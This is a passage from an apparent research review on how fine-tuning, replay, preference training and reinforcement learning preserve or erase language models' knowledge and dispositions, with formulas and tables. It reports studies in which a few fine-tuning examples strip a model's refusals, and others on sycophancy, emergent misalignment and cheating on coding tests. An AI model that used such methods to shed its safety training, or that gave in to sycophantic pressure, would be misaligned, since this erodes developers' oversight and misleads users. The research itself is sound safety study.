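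For large models, there is usually no comparison model that never learned the removed facts. Deeb and Roger had one for the invented birthdays, but for facts from pretraining they had to choose facts that were independent of one another. Even with a comparison model, measured recovery may depend on the test format, since an unlearned model may recover quickly on multiple-choice questions and slowly in free text. Training settings add further uncertainty. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly outperformed another method at one learning rate and did much worse than it at a rate five times as high.

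### From knowledge to dispositions

It is harder to define a model that never learned a disposition than one that never learned a set of facts. A model trained on no text about viruses lacks the facts about them and has to be given them. But almost any fluent model can agree with a user or try to answer a dangerous request, even if its training data contained few examples of either. Filtering the training data can therefore keep out facts much more easily than tendencies like these.

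O'Brien and colleagues suspect this explains why filtering protected their models, while filtering out toxic or harmful text has had mixed results elsewhere. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This fits earlier findings that toxic forum text made models easier to correct and that a model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training. The explanation is speculative because O'Brien and colleagues did not remove both a fact and a disposition from the same model.

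The distinction between hiding and removing probably carries over to dispositions. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to say "I don't know" could still complete at least 98% of the biographies, so it had learned to decline while forgetting almost nothing. Refusal training may work the same way. When Yoon and colleagues used safety training instead of unlearning, similarly worded data brought the facts back far more easily. For a disposition, the closest equivalent to a model that never learned the facts is one that behaves the same way but never had the earlier training. A reversed behaviour also came back faster than such a model learned it.

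The results on facts also suggest that a disposition learned in pretraining should be harder to remove than one learned in a short fine-tuning run. GPT-4o's recovery from emergent misalignment after about 140 examples fits this, since its misalignment came from fine-tuning. A direct test would train an equally strong disposition into two models, one during pretraining and the other during fine-tuning, and count the examples needed to remove it from each.

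## Forgetting during fine-tuning and what it leaves behind

Unlearning is deliberate, but training a model on something new can also unintentionally weaken or erase its earlier knowledge and behaviour. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It matters to developers who want to preserve a disposition, because they need to know how much unrelated data would erase it. Most of the research measures facts, skills or the prediction of general text, so it provides only indirect evidence about dispositions.

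### How forgetting grows with fine-tuning

In an early attempt to fit a formula to forgetting, Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B with LoRA. The new data were either recent news articles or OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measure of forgetting was how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's own choices of next token on Wikipedia text. Forgetting $L_f$ rose in nearly a straight line as the loss on the new data, $L_{ft}$, fell:

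$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for news, and $s$ is a constant for each dataset. Both losses followed power laws in the number of training steps and the number of trained parameters. Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't avoid forgetting, because both reduce forgetting only by reducing how much the model learns.

The same experiment included a small test of one disposition, refusing harmful requests. The original model refused 32 of 50. After fine-tuning on at most 8,320 examples (260 steps of 32), the model trained on news refused 24 and the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither dataset was meant to weaken refusals. Kalajdzievski suggests that OpenOrca reduced them more because it trained the model to follow instructions, and harmful requests are instructions too. If so, its examples were not entirely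 neutral, and some of this forgetting was a weak form of overriding.

The trade-off between learning and forgetting also depends on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters on assistant conversations. Among versions with the same loss on those conversations, the ones trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. The change a step makes to the model's internal representations is roughly proportional to the step's size, but the improvement in loss grows more slowly. Reaching a given loss in large steps therefore changes the original model more, so some of the forgetting is not necessary for learning.

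The most useful formula for the amount of data comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as computer code, emails and medical papers. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of new text and the share of pretraining data mixed into it. The loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, $L_{pt}$, fitted

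$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^0 + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_{pt}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of different fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the replayed share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

For code from GitHub, the constants are $A = 85$, $B = 1{,}512$, $E = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.61$ and $\beta = 0.33$. Take the smallest model, with 41 million parameters, and 30 million tokens of code without replay. Then $D^\beta$ is about 293 and $N^\alpha$ about 44,000, so the loss on pretraining text rises by

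$$\frac{85 \times 293}{44{,}000} + 0.05 \approx 0.62$$

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls to 54% of what it was. The table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of code and for 1% replay.

| Different tokens of code | Rise in loss, no replay | Rise in loss, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
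| 3 million | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 30 million | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Forgetting starts early. Using 100 times as much code multiplies the part of the loss that depends on the amount of code by less than five. These figures compare separate runs, each stopped when the model predicted unseen code best. Runs with more code took more steps to reach that point. In the formula, larger models forget less because $N$ is in the denominator.

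### How little replay is enough

Bethune and colleagues recommend that pretraining data make up 1% of the fine-tuning mixture. Adding this much had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new text. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining data when it reached its best score on the new text.

Bethune and colleagues describe this amount of replay as shielding a model from forgetting, which slightly overstates its effect. In the GitHub example, replay removes about 82% of the part of the loss that depends on the new data. Replay helps most where forgetting is worst. The same calculation with their other constants gives a reduction of about half for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, and over 96% for a set of mathematics problems, which doesn't. The constant $E$ remains in every case, and Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning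 rate. Fine-tuning used a higher rate than the last part of pretraining, which undoes some of the benefit of having lowered the rate there, whatever the data.

As in the shipping experiment, a small share of the data can decide the outcome when the rest is neutral. Here, 1% can be enough because text about chemistry or code mostly doesn't contradict what a model knows about other subjects. If every new example contradicted the old behaviour, 1% would probably not be enough. The pretraining text also has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues repeated a limited stock of it many times, the smallest model began to memorise it and forgot more of the rest.

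### Forgetting in released models

These experiments mostly fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of text, but companies use broader mixtures. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to knowledge in practice by comparing nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions.

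An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some answers and gain others. Kalajdzievski saw an example of this. Fine-tuning on OpenOrca lowered accuracy on a set of science questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, yet the two versions of the model chose the same answer just 67.2% of the time. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses, which for questions with $k$ options they estimate as

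$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no answers improve. The raw figure is 10%, chance accounts for 2%, and 8% remains. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

They call forgetting low if it affects under 10% of questions, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above that. Instruction tuning and further pretraining on code or maths caused low to moderate forgetting. Training base models to reason step by step caused a similar amount overall, but high forgetting on questions about culture. It also produced large gains in maths and logic. Seven of the ten earlier studies in their comparison had reported high forgetting.

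Ordinary post-training causes less forgetting than the laboratory work had suggested, but "low" forgetting can still mean that a model gets one in twelve questions wrong that it used to get right. Harmon and colleagues did not isolate the reason for the difference. Broader training data are a plausible explanation, because they cover more of the earlier material. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the result doesn't show that refusals or honesty survive equally well.

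Some of the measured forgetting may not be a loss of knowledge. One maths model appeared to forget a great deal, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Some coding models answered a question about a US president and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

### Loss of access and loss of content

Such cases raise the same question as unlearning: has the model lost something, or only stopped using it? Kotha and colleagues found in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities that seem lost, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026).

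Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people. They pretrained a model on 100,000 biographies, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers it could not have worked out from the first. It got almost all of them right, and still got 96% right when they ran the same test after the training on new people had ended.

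This shows that the facts had survived, but half of the old questions is a lot of data, so it doesn't show that a small amount can restore access to them. A second experiment, on refusals, used far less data. Zheng and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B for ten passes over ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity. The share of harmful requests that it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Ten passes over ten refusals brought the share back to about 99%. They conclude that the safety training was still there, which is plausible. But the ten refusals also taught the behaviour directly, so it would be useful to test the same refusals on a model without safety training.

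Palit and colleagues explain how a network can lose facts and then recover them. They pretrained a small network on two groups of invented people, with each group's home towns, employers and other details drawn from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. When the new people's details came from both lists, recall of the first group declined slowly without collapsing.

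In their simplified model, the internal representation of each question has a part that all questions share, with strength $\alpha$, and a part of its own. Training on the new facts then moves the representation $h$ of every old fact at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the error on the new facts. If all the new answers come from one list, the errors agree, and every old fact shifts toward that list together. The shift drowns out the first group's answers but leaves the differences between the facts almost unchanged. Later the network has to tell the new people apart. It rescales every representation to a fixed length, so a large shared part leaves little room for individual details, and training shrinks the shared part again. The old answers then reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate, and these cause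 the lasting loss.

Interventions support this account. Subtracting the common shift from the small network's outputs removed the collapse completely. In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the facts that fine-tuning had hidden, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

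Recovery without any intervention was less general. OLMo 2 recovered old facts when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, but not when they were the makers of real products. This is probably because a product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful. Palit and colleagues expect this kind of recovery to be weaker on real data.

They tested only facts, but a habit such as refusing seems at least as susceptible to a shared shift. Fine-tuning examples that all comply with the user could push responses to many other prompts in the same direction. This would fit the finding that blocking a few internal directions prevented emergent misalignment. It would also explain how ten examples can remove a disposition that took far more examples to train, and how ten more can restore it.

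### Early exposure to later data

If forgetting depends on where the new training pushes the model, it should also depend on how the model stored the old behaviour. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included one pass through part or all of the music text, which made up at most about 3% of that data.

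After post-training, models with and without this early exposure predicted music text about equally well, but after the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. As in Lu and colleagues' experiment on refusals, tests before the last stage would not have shown the difference.

More exposure also means more training on music, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model saw each music token exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best results immediately afterwards, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry stage. Timing therefore matters as well as amount, and a developer has to trade performance right after post-training against performance after later fine-tuning.

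Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and leaves weak ones near zero. If a pattern of strength $\beta$ occurs only in music text, and music makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the pattern's effective strength is $\alpha\beta$. The network learns the pattern if this exceeds a threshold. Post-training can then build on it, and later fine-tuning on chemistry text doesn't change it because chemistry text never activates it. Without music in pretraining, the pattern stays at zero. Post-training then has to alter patterns that music shares with other text, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites them.

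The results mostly held at 1 billion parameters. One exception was post-training on FLAN, a large set of instructions, where early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the instruction training and learning the new task. It did help with a more modern mixture that included chat and safety examples. In the released OLMo 2 7B, SFT examples that the base model already predicted well lost about a quarter as much in later fine-tuning as unfamiliar ones, even when the SFT model predicted both equally well. This result is a correlation, since nobody controlled what the base model had seen.

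Early exposure alone is probably not enough. Lu and colleagues found that training on another 500 million tokens of web text erased the protection gained from earlier safety text. In the music experiments, the early examples were spread through pretraining, and most of the experiments used the same material again in post-training.

### Whether long pretraining makes models fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same assistant conversations. The version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the one with 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions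 and about 2% lower on general tests. The counting model predicts roughly the opposite, that a well-practised habit is harder to lose.

The versions came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later one differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The same noise or fine-tuning did more damage to predictions of general text in models that had more pretraining.

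They prove a version of this for two-layer linear networks, which learn features one at a time in order of strength. When the network learns feature $n$, of strength $\sigma_n$, its loss after random noise changes by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning the feature reduces the error but also gives the noise something new to damage. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

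Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate rather than to the extra data itself. As the rate falls, pretraining moves the model into sharper regions, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss more. The controlled experiments don't rule this out because, although every run ended at a rate of zero, the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), small models forgot less during fine-tuning when pretraining methods kept them in flatter regions of the loss landscape. If sharpness causes the forgetting, developers can avoid some of the extra forgetting that comes with longer pretraining.

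The effect may also need an extreme amount of pretraining relative to model size. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Whether models of that size become fragile at such ratios is an open question.

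General fragility doesn't imply that any particular disposition is easy to override. The heavily pretrained OLMo-1B lost more of its general ability, but it also learned to follow instructions less well. Still, the finding suggests another explanation for the faster reversal that Ji and colleagues saw in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. If more pretraining makes a model more sensitive to every update, the same negative examples would disturb the later versions more, even without a pull in any particular direction.

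## Preference training and reinforcement learning, in experiments and in released models

The experiments on forgetting mostly used SFT. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so the outcome depends more directly on how often it already shows a behaviour.

### Rewards and rare behaviours

Developers who train a model on rewards often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that best balances reward against penalty:

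$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for response $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO trains toward the same distribution without a separate reward model.

Suppose a model gives a frank answer 1 time in 1,000, and all its other answers earn the same, lower reward. The odds against frankness are 999 to 1. Training multiplies the odds in its favour by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward advantage, so even odds require

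$$\Delta = \beta \ln 999 \approx 6.9\beta$$

An answer that starts at 1 in a million needs an advantage of $13.8\beta$, only twice as much. As in the character model, the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against the answer. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original relative odds, so a pretrained habit that doesn't affect the reward should survive. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

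The formula describes the best possible result and has no term for the amount of training. To get there, the model has to produce the rare answer, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that appear. The one-parameter learner shows how much this matters. In SFT, every example shows the new behaviour B. In reinforcement learning, the model produces B with probability $p$, and only then does its parameter rise, by $\eta(1-p)$. The average change per sample is $\eta p(1-p)$. With a reward of 1 for B, 0 for anything else and no penalty, going from odds of $R$ to 1 against B to even odds takes about

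$$n \approx \frac{R + 2\ln R}{\eta}$$

samples.

| Prior odds against B | Reward advantage for even odds | SFT examples, $\eta = 0.1$ | Reinforcement learning samples, $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | $4.6\beta$ | about 56 | about 1,080 |
| 999 to 1 | $6.9\beta$ | about 79 | about 10,100 |
| 9,999 to 1 | $9.2\beta$ | about 102 | about 100,200 |

The number of samples grows almost in proportion to the odds, while the other two columns grow slowly. Real algorithms rescale the rewards and draw several samples per prompt, which changes the totals, but they still can't reinforce a response that never appears. Such a response can become more common only indirectly, for example when training on a related response changes parameters that both depend on. SFT can teach behaviour that the model rarely shows, which is one reason to use it first.

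*MInTRL* (2026) treats training on a limited number of samples as if every unseen response had no reward. It addresses this by correcting a few tokens in the model's own answers. If each corrected token has a probability of at least $\nu$, $N$ corrections can produce responses up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times less likely than those the model would produce by itself. With $\nu = 0.01$, two corrections can produce responses up to 10,000 times less likely. But the model may not learn reliably from corrected answers that are too unlikely.

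### Which stage moves a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout SFT and preference training to trace when models acquire their opinions. They asked the copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

SFT shifted the answers early in training, toward the stances in its data. On immigration, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more neutral when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, made it only 1 point more neutral and 15 points more supportive. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the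 Alpaca ones were supportive, although neither dataset was built mainly to teach opinions.

Preference training on two popular datasets generally had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, though some of their figures are fairly large. On climate change, support rose by 27 points with SimPO, 20 with PPO and 1 with DPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference, and PPO is a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty.

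Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style, so they wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answers were the preferred ones, DPO shifted support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO by 15 and PPO by none. When they swapped the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

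The formula for penalized rewards predicts this asymmetry. If training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 10, a stance that starts at 40% ends at 87%, while one that starts at 5% ends at 34%. The penalty is a likely cause of PPO's lack of movement, since weakening it allowed larger shifts. A shortage of samples can't be the cause, because supporting answers were already common.

The contrast between preferred and rejected answers therefore seems to matter more than the training stage. Blank and colleagues' results fit this, since their preferred answers came from a more sycophantic model than their rejected answers did.

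SFT also appears to set most of the safety-related behaviour of Gemini models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the production models on tests including ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at coding tasks. The team had not expected this and doesn't extend the claim to other model families. If earlier models wrote some of the SFT answers, those answers could also pass on the effects of the earlier models' reinforcement learning.

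An unwanted trait can be hard to remove even when researchers know which training stage it came from. In a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the team at Google DeepMind reports that filtering bad examples out of the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Filtering also worked poorly on Blank and colleagues' preference data.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and SFT

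Reinforcement learning often disturbs a model's other behaviour less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for both methods. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests. The SFT models lost much more, especially after training on maths. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

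The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, did predict forgetting. A simple curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image network. The image network was trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused a lot of forgetting, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused even less than reinforcement learning did.

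The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct answers from a model's own output gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the original chance of a correct answer, so even this method has to move a model further to make a rarer behaviour universal. The divergence is 0.7 for a behaviour the model shows half the time and 6.9 for one it shows 1 time in 1,000.

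In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their tests of forgetting covered safety as well as skills, with two tests on safety. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

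*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a reason. In its simple classifier, SFT also fits the style of the demonstrations, which can disrupt earlier predictions even when every demonstration is correct. A reward for correctness doesn't depend on style, so it doesn't push the model to change the relative odds of equally correct wordings.

In another simplified model, from *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero. If old examples make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the old behaviour keeps a probability of $\lambda$. Reinforcement learning barely changes the old behaviour, but this result is partly assumed, because the target distribution explicitly includes that behaviour. Real networks can also use the prompt to distinguish old tasks from new ones, which may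 be why 1% replay preserved far more than 1% of earlier performance in Bethune and colleagues' experiments.

The link between distance and forgetting extends to dispositions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned preference-trained models on grade-school maths, and their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence grew. However, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the expected relationship on one dataset but often the opposite on another, though it had only six data points for each combination of model and task.

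### Challenges to the advantage of reinforcement learning

Some of the difference may come from badly chosen SFT settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on earlier abilities. They also repeated the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting. With better settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

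Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one comparison, but their SFT models then fell short on the new task. Joshi and colleagues combined a lower learning rate with smaller batches, which give the model more training steps per pass through the data. This may explain the different result.

SFT didn't always match self-distillation, which trains a model on its own answers with guidance from a copy that can see the demonstrations. On US bar exam questions, the best SFT settings gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on earlier abilities, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Most of the comparisons were with self-distillation, so there is less evidence comparing carefully tuned SFT with reinforcement learning. For both SFT and self-distillation, most of the forgetting appeared in tests that required a written response, including the safety tests, and not in multiple-choice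 tests.

Reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in a row. The table shows its average accuracy on each task immediately after learning it and after all five. GRPO and GSPO are two common reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Right after each task | After all five tasks |
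|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| GSPO's accuracy with Luo and colleagues' protection | 69.7% | 67.3% |

According to Luo and colleagues, the problem is that the penalty limits changes to the model's answers on prompts from the current task, while forgetting happens on prompts from earlier tasks. The penalty still cut GRPO's loss in this model from about 11 points to 6.5, but they report no consistent benefit across model sizes. Their method instead limits how much training can change the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. By the same reasoning, a penalty measured on maths prompts does not directly protect a model's refusals.

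Reinforcement learning may also be slower than SFT. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), it preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. A method that stays close to the starting model is less useful for replacing a disposition than for keeping one. But reinforcement learning can still change dispositions. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, it changed most alignment scores more than the choice of documents did.

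### Released models before and after post-training

Researchers can compare a released base model with its post-trained version without training anything new, so they can cover dozens of models. Such comparisons can show that a disposition changed, but seldom how much data it took. Developers rarely disclose the amount of post-training data, and they change the data, the training methods and often the prompt format together. A base model may also have gone through midtraining on questions and answers, so it doesn't necessarily show what pretraining alone produced.

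In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants. A model scores well if it gives high probability to the choices people made.

Base models nearly always did better than their post-trained versions. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but for instruction-trained Qwen models it widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. More post-training could explain the trend, but the comparison doesn't measure how much each model received. The base models were also improving at the task, which left more room for post-training to lower their performance.

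Post-training lowered the models' accuracy at predicting people. Greater certainty alone would not have done this, because it would have left their most probable choices unchanged. The largest gaps were in reasoning and in experiments on language. In reasoning, the training may conflict directly with human-like behaviour, because it rewards correct answers and people make mistakes. The loss on language experiments looks more like wash-out. Post-training can also improve predictions of people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted them better on experiments outside its training data.

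Sycophancy shows why a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models on questions with one true and one false option. They measured how strongly a model favours the truth by

$$S = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

and compared $S$ with and without pressure, such as a user or an expert endorsing the false answer. A model gives in only if the pressure lowers $S$ by more than its initial margin. If pressure lowers $S$ by 2 in two models, one that starts at 3 will hold firm and one that starts at 1 will give in, although both are equally easy to push.

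Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning reduced the rate of giving in to pressure on the same items from 23.3% to 16.3%. The improvement came mainly from larger initial margins, meaning that tuned models were more confident in the facts before the pressure began. After allowing for each model's typical margin, De Marez and colleagues could not detect an overall difference in how far pressure moved base and tuned models. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that tuning overrode a tendency to agree.

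The effect also depended on model size. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In the smallest models, tuning raised the margin only modestly and seemed to make them less robust. The instruction-tuned models had been through each developer's whole pipeline, so the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

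*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) compares a model's internal computations before and after fine-tuning. It splits each fine-tuned layer's output into what the pretrained layer would have computed and the remainder. The remainder contributed much less on ordinary web text than on chat prompts. Fine-tuning's influence therefore varies with the input, as one would expect if some of the changes are narrow.

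Traces of pretraining can also remain in tasks where they only hurt performance. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to continue text would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks that have nothing to do with likelihood, such as decoding a simple cipher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

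The formula for penalized rewards would produce a similar pattern if correct answers earned equal rewards but started with different probabilities. A lack of practice with unusual text could also explain the pattern, so it may reflect limited ability as well as a disposition.

Training for reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 improved on its predecessors, but it still scored higher and used fewer reasoning tokens when the examples or tasks were more probable. Later reasoning models may show less of the effect. OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning o1 received, so these results can't show how much more would remove the effect entirely.

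## Comparisons across model sizes

Instruction tuning made most released models less sycophantic, but it seemed to make some of the smallest more so. Overriding a disposition could take more or less data in a larger model. Larger models predict their pretraining text better, and many have also seen more of it, so their dispositions may take more data to change. But larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which should make their dispositions easier to change.

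Earlier findings on model size are mixed. In a survey of them, Canale lists evidence that larger models were more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning data, but also that among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to provoke into bad answers. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) was unrelated to size within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

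In the character model, an override takes $\ln R / \ln r$ examples, so a larger model can need more examples because it starts at higher odds $R$ against the new behaviour, or fewer because it learns more from each one. Suppose a small model starts at odds of 99 to 1 and a large one at 9,801 to 1, which doubles $\ln R$. If the likelihood ratio $r$ per example is the same for both, the large model needs twice as many examples. If $r$ is 4 for the small model and 16 for the large one, they need the same number. Which effect is larger has to be determined by experiment, and the answer depends a lot on what the experiment measures.

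### Correcting the same tendencies at seven sizes

Canale's pilot study is the most direct measurement. He used the same recipe to correct the same tendencies in seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He trained a small LoRA adapter on each, holding under 2% of the parameters in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest. The learning rate was constant, and each step used 32 new examples. He tested the models at widening intervals, so each result is a range, such as 128 to 256 examples.

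Besides the 5% target for risky answers, he allowed at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA. For sycophancy, the questions began with a persona, such as a journalist who distrusts language research, and he allowed the model to match the persona's view at most 55% of the time. As in consistency training, the target was the model's own answer without the persona.

The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so the exponent of −0.52 for risky dispositions implies

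$$144^{-0.52} \approx \frac{1}{13}$$

or about 13 times fewer examples, at about 11 times the total compute. For false answers, the exponent of −1.05 means about 185 times fewer examples and slightly less compute.

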